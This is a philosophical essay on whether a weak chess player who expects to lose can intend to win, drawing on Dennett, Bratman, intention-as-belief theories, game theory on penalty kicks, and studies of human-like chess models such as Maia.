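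Dennett's direct reply to Stich, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), returns to the lemonade stand. A glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back 11 cents. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologise and hand over two more cents, because we think he wanted to give the right change and believed he had. Dennett also denied that being rational requires believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, although he had earlier described an ideally rational system that way.

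This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim. The boy's goal predicts how he will respond to his mistake, but predicting the mistake itself takes some knowledge of how children do sums. Dennett accepted that people predict lapses, such as an opponent forgetting about your knight once you move your queen. He thought these predictions relied on loose generalisations about human weakness, and that anyone who made them rigorous would be taking the design stance. Stich's own theory is that we measure other people against ourselves instead of against an ideal, so familiar mistakes don't puzzle us the way bizarre ones do. If he is right, Ben's mistakes may be easiest to predict for someone who would nearly have made them too.

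### A formula for imperfect players

The noisy-rational model is a simple mathematical version of the soft line. It makes the probability of each move proportional to exp(β × its value), where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x:

P(move) = exp(β × value of the move) / the sum of exp(β × value) over all available moves

The number β measures how reliably the player picks better moves. Suppose Ben can choose among three moves. One loses nothing, another loses a pawn, and the last loses a bishop, which is worth about three pawns.

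| Move | Value in pawns | Probability if β = 2 | Probability if β = 0.2 | Probability if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0 | 88% | 42% | 33% |
| Loses a pawn | −1 | 12% | 35% | 33% |
| Loses a bishop | −3 | 0.2% | 23% | 33% |

If β is 2, knowing that Ben wants to keep his pieces is almost enough to predict his move. If β is 0.2, it barely helps, since he is only nine percentage points more likely to choose the best move than if he moved at random. But even a slight preference for better moves becomes detectable over many moves. If Ben faced this choice 400 times, or forty times in each of ten games, his moves would typically favour the hypothesis that β is 0.2 over the hypothesis that he moves at random by more than 80,000 to 1. A very poor player's goal can therefore help predict his overall pattern of play in a match, even though it barely helps predict any single move.

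The model's weakness is that it assumes the chance of a mistake depends only on how bad the mistake is. Leaving a queen where a pawn can take it is as bad as losing it to a quiet reply six moves later. Ben will rarely make the first mistake, but he may make the second every time he can. His mistakes depend on what he can see, and players of his strength probably overlook many of the same things.

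### Predicting weak players without mentioning winning

Online chess has let researchers measure how regular these mistakes are. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) sorted games from the website Lichess into nine bands by player rating, from 1100 to 1900. They took about 500,000 test positions from each band and checked whether a program chose the same move as the human in each position.

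Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, chose the same move as the human player 33–41% of the time, depending on the version and the players. With thirty legal moves, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. So predicting that a player will make the best move, as in Dennett's method, works far better than chance even for weak players, although it is still wrong more than half the time.

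Weakening a chess engine evidently doesn't give it human weaknesses. To test whether weaker engines predict weak players better, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level of player. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, reached at most 46% accuracy, and its accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings.

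They then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band, to predict the move a person would play next. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to 52.9%, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. It also predicted blunders better than Leela did. The version trained on players rated 1100 peaked at 50.8%, about two percentage points below the peak for the version trained on players rated 1900. So weak players are nearly as predictable as stronger ones once the predictor has learned their typical mistakes.

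Later models do better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same positions. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, a model trained on the written record of moves, much as a language model is trained on text. These figures are all well above Stockfish's 41%, though that result comes from other positions, so the comparison is not exact.

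Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added each player's remaining time and the speed of recent moves to their model's inputs. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, which leave out positions where time is short, the model scored 57.88% against Maia-3's 57.46%. When players had less than 5% of their time left, it was ahead by nearly five percentage points.

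Dziwniel and Lu also show how much a player's moves can worsen without any obvious change of goal. Players with plenty of time lost an average of 0.6 pawns per move compared with the engine's best move, while players in severe time trouble lost 1.36. On boards where people were short of time and blundered 11.6% of the time, a smaller version of the model blundered 11.4% of the time. When Dziwniel and Lu gave it the same boards with plenty of time on the clock, it blundered 9.0% of the time. The players in time trouble presumably wanted to win as much as before, but they had less time to find good moves.

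### Does a better predictor without a goal remove the goal?

The chess model Maia picks the move a human is most likely to play, without working out which move would win. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search ahead for good continuations, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by five to ten percentage points. If the best way to predict a weak player's moves doesn't use the goal of winning, weak players may seem to be what Orseau and colleagues call devices, things we describe better by a rule than by a goal.

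This conclusion would be premature, partly because the rule is so long. Maia-3 consists of 79 million numbers that its makers set by training it on an enormous number of games, whereas "he wants to win and plays like someone rated 1500" fits on one line. Under Orseau's method, a longer description has to predict much better to make up for its length. The goal also shaped what Maia learned, because almost everyone whose games were used to train it was presumably trying to win. Both Maia and Maia-3 even have a second output that predicts who will win the game, though they don't use it to choose the move.

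The two descriptions would also give different predictions if the organisers reversed the rule about checkmate, so that the player who got checkmated scored the point. Every version of Maia receives the position, and some also receive the recent moves or the players' ratings, but none receives the rules. Maia would therefore keep predicting ordinary moves until it had been trained on thousands of games played under the new rule, whereas a spectator who knew that both players wanted the point would change their predictions at once.

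The research on Maia even contains some evidence of intentions. The best move in a chess position hardly depends on how the players reached it. Yet Maia predicted people's moves about three percentage points better when it was also given the last six moves by each side. Monroe and colleagues found a similar improvement, and suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses that make their later choices more predictable. Bratman's theory predicts this, since someone who has settled on an attack tends to carry on with it. But the improvement could also arise because a player who has been looking at one side of the board keeps looking there.

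Another reason not to rest Ben's intentions on a model like Maia is that such models capture the population at a given skill level, according to *Matilda* (2026), which models how individual players depart from the norm. Earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points of accuracy by adapting Maia to one person, using at least 5,000 of that person's games. A later method needs only about twenty. Without this adjustment, the model predicts Ben from what thousands of other people did, and it is hard to see how their moves could make it true that Ben wants to win.

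### Knowing who will win but not how

An observer can't predict a very strong player's moves because the observer isn't good enough at the game to find them. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. He can't foresee either man's moves. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, which is the same guess for both players. But he does expect the game to end with Kasparov winning.

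Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell at any junction which way his friend will turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of the city. We usually predict something by working forwards from its present state. Here he can predict the outcome without the steps, provided he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets well enough.

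*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about Stockfish 17. It adds that we don't predict the result just by combining our best guesses about the moves. Suppose Ben is playing Stockfish and predicts each of its moves. An opponent who played the moves he predicted would be about as strong as Ben and might well lose to him. When Stockfish plays a different move, Ben should usually conclude that he has missed something and that his position is worse than he thought.

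Something can be an agent even if its individual moves are unpredictable, but a predictable outcome isn't enough to make it one. A pinball bounces unpredictably and nearly always ends up in the hole at the bottom. If someone covers the hole, though, the ball comes to rest on the cover, whereas a driver heading to the airport who finds the road closed looks for another route.

The airport example is easier than chess in one respect, because nobody is trying to make the passenger miss his flight. In the chess game, Mr G wants to win as much as Kasparov does. If wanting to win were enough to predict a win, we would have to predict that both of them will win the same game. Kasparov has the advantage because he is stronger than Mr G, which depends on the skill of both players. If Kasparov faced an even stronger opponent, we would predict that he would lose, but we would still think he wanted to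 win.

In computer chess, for example, Monroe and colleagues gave the engine Leela a new network, which raised its rating by more than 100 points compared with an older one. Under the rating formula, a 100-point advantage raises the expected score per game from 0.5 to 0.64. The new network changed Leela's strength but not its goal. Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a major knockout tournament for engines. Someone who knew only that both programs play to win could not have predicted the winner better than chance.

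To predict the result of a game, we need to know both what the players want and how strong they are. A bookmaker can set odds on Ana's match against Ben from their ratings, without considering what either of them wants. But ratings come from past games, and they predict the next one well only if the players keep trying to win. If Kasparov badly wanted to lose to Mr G, he would almost certainly manage it, and his rating would mislead everyone who relied on it.

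### Games that reward being unpredictable

Kasparov's strength does not depend on being hard to predict, but in some games that is the only skill. In matching pennies, Ana and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Ana wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ.

Suppose Ana shows heads 60% of the time and Ben notices. He can show tails every time and win 60% of the rounds. If she shows heads with probability p, he wins with probability p by showing tails and 1 − p by showing heads. He will choose whichever is larger, so she does best by setting p at 1/2, which makes the larger one as small as possible. The same reasoning applies to Ben. When both choose at random with equal chances, each wins half the rounds and neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

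Ana's goal no longer helps us predict her next move. Heads and tails give her the same chance of winning, so the noisy-rational formula assigns them equal probability for any value of β. She may be concentrating hard on winning, but MacDermott's measure of goal-directedness would still give her a score of 0, as it does for any goal that an agent's choices can't affect.

Her goal does predict that her choices will have no pattern that Ben could use. A machine that tossed a fair coin would produce the same record, so a more telling prediction is that she will exploit any bias in Ben's choices. If he starts showing tails 70% of the time, Ana should notice and show tails every time, which would win her 70% of the rounds, while the machine would keep choosing at random.

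People don't always play as the theory recommends. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play a similar game once for money. A match paid the player in Ana's role 80 cents and a mismatch paid 40 cents. When they raised the prize for matching on one side to $3.20, the theory still predicted that she would choose that side half the time, because her opponent should learn to avoid it. But 96% of the players in her role chose it. Although only 16% of their opponents did the same, that side was still the better choice, worth about 85 cents on average against 74 cents for the other. In this version, predicting the moves from "she wants the money" would have worked much better than relying on the equilibrium.

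Professional footballers play a version of this game for higher stakes. The ball reaches the goal so quickly after a penalty kick that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalties from professional matches. Kickers find it easier to shoot to one side, which for a right-footed player is his own left, and Palacios-Huerta called this the natural side. The kickers scored at these rates:

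| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to his natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kicker shoots to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

If kickers always chose their natural side, goalkeepers would always go there too, and the other side would become the better choice. The goalkeeper can remove the kicker's reason to prefer either side by going to the natural side with a probability q that makes both equally good:

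69.9q + 92.9(1 − q) = 95.0q + 58.3(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.58, and the kicker then scores about 80% of the time whichever side he picks. The same calculation for the goalkeeper shows that the kicker should choose his natural side 61% of the time. In the actual matches, goalkeepers went to the kicker's natural side 57.7% of the time, and kickers shot there 60.0% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also examined 42 kickers and goalkeepers individually, and nearly all of them were about equally successful on both sides. Their choices didn't seem to depend on their previous ones.

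Anyone who knows what the kicker and goalkeeper want, and how well kickers score from each side, can therefore predict the overall proportions to within two percentage points. On a single kick, the same person can do little better than guess the kicker's natural side, which is right 60% of the time. Goalkeepers concede about four penalties in five, but nobody infers from this that they intend to concede.

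The fit is less impressive for individual players than for the totals, because few players take enough penalties for a test to detect small habits. Goalkeepers also seem to stay in the middle too rarely. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues and found that kickers aimed at the middle 79 times, but goalkeepers stayed there only 11 times. This may still be good play, since kickers would shoot to the middle more often if goalkeepers stayed there less. Or goalkeepers may dislike standing still while the ball flies past them, in which case saving the penalty is not their only goal.

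### Moves, results and corrections

It is more reasonable to require that an agent's goal predict what the agent avoids and corrects than that it predict individual moves or results. If the goal had to predict individual moves, neither Kasparov nor a good penalty taker would count as an agent. If it had to predict results, at most one side in any contest could have the goal of winning. A spectator who can't guess Kasparov's next move can still be confident that he won't leave his queen to be taken for nothing. A kicker who learns that a goalkeeper always dives left will stop shooting there, and the boy at the lemonade stand will hand over the two cents.

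These predictions depend on what the agent can notice and do. Ben will correct only the mistakes he sees, so we have to allow for his limits. But a defender of the converse claim could use that allowance to excuse any behaviour, by lowering β or inventing a suitable false belief, as with the demon who dictates Ben's moves. An observer should therefore estimate Ben's limits from separate evidence, such as his score on chess puzzles, before using the goal to predict what he will do in the match. A fair test would then change something he can notice, for instance by showing him the reply he had overlooked and letting him choose again. If he kept choosing the losing move after he understood why it lost, we would have good reason to doubt that he wanted to win that game.

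Some philosophers think that a mind could have desires that made no difference to behaviour under any conditions. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who have thoughts, feelings and hopes about the weather but no disposition to do anything. If such creatures are possible, Dennett is wrong about desires, and no experiment on their behaviour could reveal what they want. But the Weather Watchers never act, so they are not agents in the sense of things that act for ends of their own. A counterexample would have to act for an end but never change what it did to serve that end better, even when it clearly saw how. It is hard to say what would then make that its end. Someone who thinks an inner state could be enough would have to explain how that state guides the action without ever changing it.

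## Does a player who expects to lose intend to win?

Ben corrects the mistakes he notices, so in an honest match winning is his goal. Whether he intends to win is less clear. Intending something means being committed to bringing it about, but Ben expects to lose every game, so perhaps he only tries to win, or only hopes to.

"Hoping to win" is too weak a description of Ben's attitude. His mother also hopes he will win, but she only checks her phone for the result. Ben looks for the moves most likely to beat Ana, so he is at least trying to win. Speaks (2004) points out in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* that it is not irrational to hope for something we believe won't happen. The dispute is over whether someone who tries, and is committed to the attempt, also intends to succeed when he thinks he will fail.

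The answer may depend on whether Ben is said to intend to win a particular game, at least one game, or the match. If we ignore draws, he has a 9% chance of winning any particular game and a 61% chance of winning at least one of the ten. His chance of winning the match, which takes six wins, is about one in 12,000. He can reasonably expect to win at least one game, but not any particular one.

### Intention as a kind of belief

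Grice argued that intending involves believing, starting from the oddness of saying that one intends to do something but may not do it. Speaks notes that it is just as odd for a man to say that he believes he will go to a party and then that he may not go. Grice concluded in 1971 that to intend an action is to will it and to believe that willing it will lead one to do it.

David Velleman went further and described intentions as self-fulfilling expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as follows: people want to understand themselves, and this gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. Bratman objected that the same motive should make us act on expectations that are not intentions, such as the belief that we are about to trip over a step. Ben's case illustrates the objection. His firmest expectation is that he will lose, so if expectations motivated people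 in this way, he would feel some pull towards losing before anyone offered him money.

In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend the strongest version of the view, that an intention simply is a belief about what one will do, held because the action seems worth doing rather than because the evidence supports it. They give three arguments and regard none as conclusive.

- When a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, he doesn't look for evidence about his own habits. He considers the cost, the date and whether he would enjoy it, and his decision is also his answer to her question.
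- People usually express an intention by saying what they will do, which is also how they express a belief.
- Someone who intends to be in Paris in February arranges to meet her friends there and not in New York. This makes sense if she believes that she will be in Paris.

The view explains the difference between predicting a loss and deciding to lose well. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler discusses Philip Clark's example of a prizefighter, Maggie Fitzgerald, who believes that she will go down in the third round. Her reason for believing this may be her poor record against this opponent, or it may be that a gambler has offered her money to do it. Only the belief based on the bribe is an intention.

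Schwenkler complicates this with a case in which Maggie takes the bribe and sincerely believes that she will throw the fight, but lacks the nerve when the time comes. She goes down in the third round anyway, because she isn't good enough to stay on her feet. She believed, correctly and for practical reasons, that she would go down, yet it seems that she never intended to. Ben could be in the same position if he accepted the money, found that he couldn't bring himself to play badly, and lost anyway.

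Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, treats the intention and the belief as separate things, but holds that nobody can have the intention without the belief. As Schwenkler explains Clark's account, to intend to do something is to really be "going to" do it, in the sense in which a person was going to buy a Ford until she saw that the Chevrolet dealer had a sale. This account counts against saying that Ben intended to win. He may have been going to play his best, but after most of his losses it would be odd to say that he had been going to win.

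Some people say, without qualification, that intention and expectation are the same thing. In an online discussion, one writer defended this view with the example of a well-designed temperature controller. If it expected the room to end up colder than its setting, it would already be putting out more heat, so it must expect the temperature it aims for. A critic answered that he had once intended to catch a train without expecting to. He ran for it as fast as he could, thinking he was too late, and reached the platform a few minutes after the departure time, but he caught the train because it was late too.

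The writer replied that the runner may have expected only to arrive after the scheduled time, which is compatible with catching a delayed train. Or he may have intended to catch the train if it was late. This doesn't fit the runner's description, since he says he had no expectation of catching it. The writer's other suggestion is more useful. In the final of a school tournament, he quickly became certain he would lose and stopped thinking about the result. He decided to give nothing away and to score whenever he could. With about thirty seconds left he realised he might win, and he did. So a competitor can replace an aim he doesn't expect to achieve with one he does, such as playing each move as well as he can. Ben might do this too, but we would still need a word for his attitude to winning, since winning is what makes one move better than another.

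### Ten carbon copies

The best-known counterexample to the belief condition is Davidson's man with the carbon paper, who makes ten copies intentionally while doubting that he is making them. He seems to intend to make ten copies without believing that he will.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, as Bratman makes clear. The example shows only that the following three claims can't all be true:

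- Whoever intends to do something believes that he will do it.
- Whoever does something intentionally intends to do it.
- People sometimes do things intentionally while doubting that they are doing them.

Davidson's example supports the claim about doubt. But someone who accepts the example can still keep the belief condition by denying that we intend everything we do intentionally. On this view, the man intended to press hard, or to try for ten copies, and made the ten copies intentionally without intending to make them. So the carbon copies alone don't refute Grice. Forgetful people, like the one who intends to post the bills, are better counterexamples. In Bratman's version, he plans to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doesn't believe he will remember to. Stopping is still his plan, and it seems perverse to deny that he intends it.

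Marušić and Schwenkler answer both kinds of example by saying that the intention is partial, and that the belief is partial in just the same way. They discuss Isaac, a good but imperfect basketball player taking a free throw. Isaac can't rationally believe outright that he will score, and on their view he doesn't outright intend to score either. He intends to score provided that he doesn't shoot badly, and he believes that he will score provided that he doesn't shoot badly. They distinguish preconditions of this sort, without which he could not succeed, from conditions under which he would choose to do something else. If we spell out Ben's intention in the same way, it comes to something like this:

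Ben intends, provided that Ana makes a serious mistake and he notices it, to win the game, if he is well enough to play.

Ana's mistake is a precondition, because the player can't win without it. His health is the other kind of condition, because with a fever he might be able to play but would rather stay at home.

This fits part of Ben's behaviour. He doesn't make plans that depend on winning, such as booking a table for a celebration, just as a traveller who fears an airline strike avoids hotel bookings she can't cancel. But the preconditions have to cover too much in Ben's case. They fail in ten games out of eleven, whereas Isaac's usually hold, because good players make most of their free throws. Ben could equally well believe that he would beat the strongest chess engine provided it made enough mistakes. A belief that is so easy to have can't distinguish a committed player from one who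 has given up. Marušić and Schwenkler would presumably look for the source of Ben's commitment in his reasons for holding the belief.

Their account does explain well why Ben needn't give up when he looks at the ratings. Someone who merely predicts an event has to revise the prediction when the evidence turns against it, but someone deciding what to do can treat evidence of difficulty as a reason to find a way round it, or to conclude that the attempt isn't worth the effort. Ben can study Ana's openings during the week, though that won't give him an even chance.

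We could also save the belief condition by weakening it to require only that the person thinks success more likely than not. Bratman rejects this because intentions have to combine into larger plans, so someone who rationally intends each of two things ought to be able to intend both together. Suppose Ben thinks he has a 60% chance of winning on Saturday against one opponent and the same chance on Sunday against another. He would meet the weaker condition for each game, but his chance of winning both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so he could not intend to win both.

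Kieran Setiya's condition, quoted in Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), is weaker still. It says that anyone who is doing something intentionally either believes that he is doing it or is more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or else is doing it by doing other things of which this is true. Ben easily meets this condition, because he puts his chance of winning at 9% and would put it at about zero if he weren't trying. The condition is about doing something intentionally, so it doesn't settle what Ben intends, but it shows that intention can be linked to belief without requiring the agent to be confident of success.

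### Two targets

Bratman rejects the belief condition, but he also thinks that people sometimes try hard for something without intending it. He argues for this in three stages, using a video game as his example.

A player in a difficult game guides a missile towards a target. She doubts that she will hit it, but she is skilled, and she hits it in just the way she was trying to. Bratman says that she hit it intentionally. So far he has no objection to saying that she also intended to hit it.

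Next she plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1, again intentionally, and misses target 2. She was trying equally hard to hit both, so if she intended to hit target 1, she must also have intended to hit target 2.

Finally, she learns that a link between the machines makes it impossible to hit both targets. If she is about to hit both at once, both machines shut down. There is a reward for hitting either one. She decides to go on playing both games, and this can be a perfectly sensible decision. Suppose that she has a 30% chance of hitting each target, independently of the other. If she plays one game, her chance of the reward is 30%. If she plays both, it is the chance of hitting exactly one:

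2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

(The numbers are invented. Under these assumptions, playing both games is better whenever her chance at each is below one half.) She hits target 1, and Bratman maintains that she does so intentionally, just as before. But her attitude to the two targets was the same, so if she intended to hit target 1, she also intended to hit target 2, and she knew that she couldn't hit both. On Bratman's planning theory, it is irrational to have two intentions that one knows to be incompatible. She was not being irrational, so she intended to hit neither. Bratman concludes that she tried to hit each target without intending to hit it, and that we can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

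It seems too weak to reply that the player of the video games intended only to hit one of the two targets, and that this is all she did intentionally. She watches each target separately, corrects each missile by what she sees of its own target, and stops when she sees that she has hit target 1. Bratman accepts the weaker description of a different case, in which a poor shot fires a single gun at a pair of targets standing close together. Similarly, when Ben's knight attacks Ana's queen and rook at once, he means to win one of the two, and Ana decides which.

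Hugh McCann replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the player does intend to hit each target and is reasonable to do so. In general our intentions should be consistent, but other considerations can outweigh this demand, as when the best way to get one of two things is to go after both. Speaks compares the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet few people would call her irrational. Bratman answers that the player needs only to try for each target, so she need not have inconsistent intentions. Speaks doubts that this will persuade Bratman's opponents, because anyone who thinks that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it will probably think that trying to do it requires this too.

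In a single game of chess, Ben has only one target, so intending to win would not conflict with any of his other intentions. He also believes that winning is unlikely, not impossible. So on Bratman's view he may well intend to win. His belief also meets Davidson's condition that we can't intend what we believe to be impossible.

The match as a whole is a harder case. Suppose Ben sets out on the first morning to win every game. His chance of winning all ten is about one in 26 billion, so he believes he won't. His ten intentions are then inconsistent with his beliefs, and by Bratman's argument he can't rationally have them all. Much better players face the same problem. A champion may set out to win every game of a long season while quite sure she will lose some. I find it hard to see anything irrational in this, or to say which games she doesn't intend to win. Bratman could say that she forms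 each intention only when the game arrives, or that she merely tries to win each one. McCann's view is simpler here, because on that view she can intend to win every game.

Ana and Ben also resemble the two linked machines, since at most one of them can win. The conflict doesn't make either of them irrational, because neither has both intentions. But someone who plays chess alone, moving for White and then for Black, is in the position of Bratman's player. She can look for White's best move and then for Black's, but she would be confused if she planned on both sides winning.

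### What Ben cannot settle

Even if Ben can intend to win without expecting to, it may matter that winning isn't up to him alone. To intend something is to treat it as settled, and we seem able to settle only what is in our own power (the settling condition). Velleman pressed this point in *How to Share an Intention* (1997), asking how one person can intend that two people do something together when the other person also has to decide. Marušić and Schwenkler hold a related view, that practical reasoning determines what we will do only so far as it is up to us, and beyond that our conclusions have to be conditional.

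Bratman replied to Velleman with the example of a man who pumps water towards a house. The water will get there only if another person opens a valve, but the man knows she will open it when she sees him pumping. He can therefore intend to pump water into the house, although she is free not to open the valve. Most ordinary intentions work this way. Someone who intends to buy bread, for example, relies on the baker to sell it.

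Ana, however, will do everything she can to stop Ben from winning. If the settling condition requires Ben to be able to predict her cooperation, he can't intend to win, only to play in certain ways. But the condition then rules out far too much. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If they are right, no player, however strong, can settle that they will win from the starting position, because the opponent has to make a mistake first. Even Ana couldn't intend to beat Ben, although she wins ten games out of eleven.

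We could relax the condition so that Ana's confidence is enough. She would then intend to win and Ben would not. But suppose Ana plays someone of exactly her own strength. Ignoring draws, each has a 50% chance and neither can predict a win, so neither would intend to win, even if both have prepared for the game all year. Under the belief condition, both could outright intend to win only if each thought her own chance was better than even. Their estimates would then add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them would be overconfident. This result is less bad than the conclusion that in every war one army meant to lose, but both come from the mistake of making a competitor's aim depend too much on how the contest is likely to go.

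It seems better to separate two parts of intention that usually occur together. One is commitment to an end, which shows in how a person looks for means and turns down whatever would get in the way. Ben has this if he spends the week studying Ana's openings and refuses her father's money because he wants to beat her. The other is treating the end as settled when making further plans, which Ben would be foolish to do. Marušić and Schwenkler take the second to be essential to outright intention, so for them Ben's intention to win is at most partial. If commitment to the end is enough, he intends to win. This commitment distinguishes him from a player who has taken a bribe, so to draw that distinction we can say he intends to win without deciding how confident of success an intention requires a person to be.

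### Lucky winners

Ben did win one game, and we can also ask whether he won it intentionally. In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien studied how people answer such questions. He gave 198 American adults four short stories about a man with a rifle. In two of them, the man desperately wants to win a shooting contest and knows he needs a bull's-eye. He is an expert with steady hands in one version. In the other, he isn't very good and his hand slips, but the wild shot hits the bull's-eye anyway and he wins. In the remaining two stories, an expert and a poor shot each kill an aunt for her money. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the man had intentionally hit the bull's-eye or intentionally killed his aunt.

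Across both kinds of story, the expert's average rating was 6.65 and the poor shot's was 5.19. Skill made more difference in the contest than in the murder. The published averages imply that the lucky novice in the contest was rated about 4, the middle of the scale. People were therefore much less willing to say that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally than that the expert did, though they didn't flatly deny it.

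Quillien thinks this happens because people call a result intentional when the agent's desire for it caused it, and they see a strong causal link only if that desire would still have produced the result in slightly different circumstances. If the wind changed slightly, the expert would still hit the bull's-eye, but the novice could easily miss. Participants' ratings of statements such as "The bull's eye was hit because Jake wanted to hit the bull's eye" followed the same pattern. Across the twelve conditions of his three studies, average ratings of cause and intention correlated at 0.98. Quillien cautions that this evidence is mostly correlational. In his analysis, ratings of cause accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the effects he was trying to explain.

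Pure chance lowered the ratings further. In another study, a game-show contestant presses a button that draws a ball at random. The ball is one of the few green ones, so she wins a car. Participants gave an average rating of 2.70 to the claim that she intentionally won it. In a different story, a woman hoping to kill a man pulls a lever that sends an arrow down one of ten paths at random. The man is standing at the end of one of the paths, and the arrow kills him. The average rating for the claim that she intentionally killed him was 6.01. Both agents wanted the result and left it to chance. Quillien suggests that the ratings differ because people see wrongdoing as a stronger cause, though the stories also differ in other ways.

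When people judge whether a success was intentional, the player's low confidence matters less than low odds. Quillien describes an experiment by Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman about Earl, an excellent bowler who believes that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are actually ordinary wooden ones, and they fall easily. Most people said that he knocked them down intentionally. One exception is a contestant who pressed a button that, unknown to her, someone had fixed to open the winning door. People denied that she opened it intentionally.

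These studies asked what the agents did intentionally, not what they intended. The novice in the story wants the bull's-eye as desperately as the expert does and aims at it, so it would be strange to say that he didn't mean to hit it. If Ben won his game with an attack he had practised for months, most people would probably say that he won it intentionally. Fewer people would say so if he was losing badly until Ana touched the wrong piece and the rules obliged her to move it and lose her queen, though he was trying just as hard. Whether people say that a competitor won intentionally is therefore a poor guide to what the competitor intended, because their answer also depends on how the result came about.

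### The same intention and a shared one

We might say that Ana and Ben have the same intention, to win, in the way that two hungry people have the same desire when each wants the last sandwich. Their intentions have less in common when we describe them more fully, since Ana intends that Ana should win and Ben intends that Ben should. But they also intend, together, to play a game of chess.

John Searle explained the difference in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) with an example about business school graduates who have all learned that the best way to help humanity is for everyone to pursue their own interests. In one version, each goes off to do this, knowing that the others will too. In another, they first meet and make a pact to help humanity together in this way. Each graduate may behave identically in the two versions, and in both they have the same aim and know that the others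 have it, but only those who made the pact have a collective intention.

Searle also pointed out that people who fight each other can be cooperating. Two boxers in a prizefight each try to hurt the other, but as part of a fight they have agreed to have. A man who creeps up on a stranger in an alley and attacks him has no such agreement. By this standard, two armies usually don't share an intention, even though they have the same kind of intention, to defeat the other side.

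Searle thought that an intention of the form "we are doing this" is a basic kind of mental state, which we can't break down into what each person intends separately. Bratman disagreed, and in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) he built shared intentions out of the planning states individuals already have. Roughly, you and I share an intention to do something if each of us intends that we do it, each intends that we do it partly because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between us. The requirement about the other's intention excludes a gangster who intends that the two of you go to New York together and plans to get you there in the boot of his car.

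Ana's plan to trap Ben's queen conflicts with his plan to save it, so for chess Bratman allows the players' plans to fit together only down to a certain level. Ana and Ben agree on when to meet, who has White and how the pieces move. Below that level, each is free to wreck the other's plans and expects the other to try. Their shared intention requires only that both intend the game to take place and that neither tries to bypass the other's part in it. Neither has to expect to win, and they don't have to be evenly matched.

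If Ben has taken money to lose, he and Ana may still share an intention to make legal moves against each other until the game ends. But Ana thinks they are playing a match that both are trying to win, and Ben doesn't intend that. He relies on her not knowing this, so he isn't being open with her either. His deception therefore damages what the two players share, as well as the result.

### The point and the game

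In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game, in short, as voluntarily attempting to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there in her hand, but she accepts rules that forbid the easy ways because those rules make the activity possible. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for play. He thought that a person who breaks the rules isn't really playing, and so can't really win. He called someone who pursues the goal but breaks the rules a cheat, and someone who follows the rules without pursuing the goal a trifler. If Ben makes legal moves in order to lose, he is a trifler in Suits's sense, however much money depends on it.

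This makes Ben's intention narrower than we have assumed so far. He wants to checkmate Ana by legal moves while she tries to stop him, not just to have the organisers record a win for him.

It may still seem puzzling that Ben wants this enough to play her at all. A person who cared about winning games would choose weaker opponents, and he could easily find some. C. Thi Nguyen offers an answer in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some people play because they value winning, or what they get by winning. Others, called striving players, take on the aim of winning for a while because they value the struggle. A striving player may refuse to read a strategy guide because easy wins would spoil the evenings with his usual opponent, and then do all he can to beat that opponent once they sit down.

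A striving player really is trying to win. Nguyen mentions party games such as Twister, in which the fun comes from falling over. Falling is funny only if the players were really trying to stay up, so they have to adopt that aim even though they would be disappointed if nobody fell. In the same way, Ben can expect to lose, choose a match that he will almost certainly lose, and fully intend to win while it lasts. An observer who wants to know whether he is playing to win should therefore look at his choices during the games, since his choice of opponent is better evidence of why he plays.

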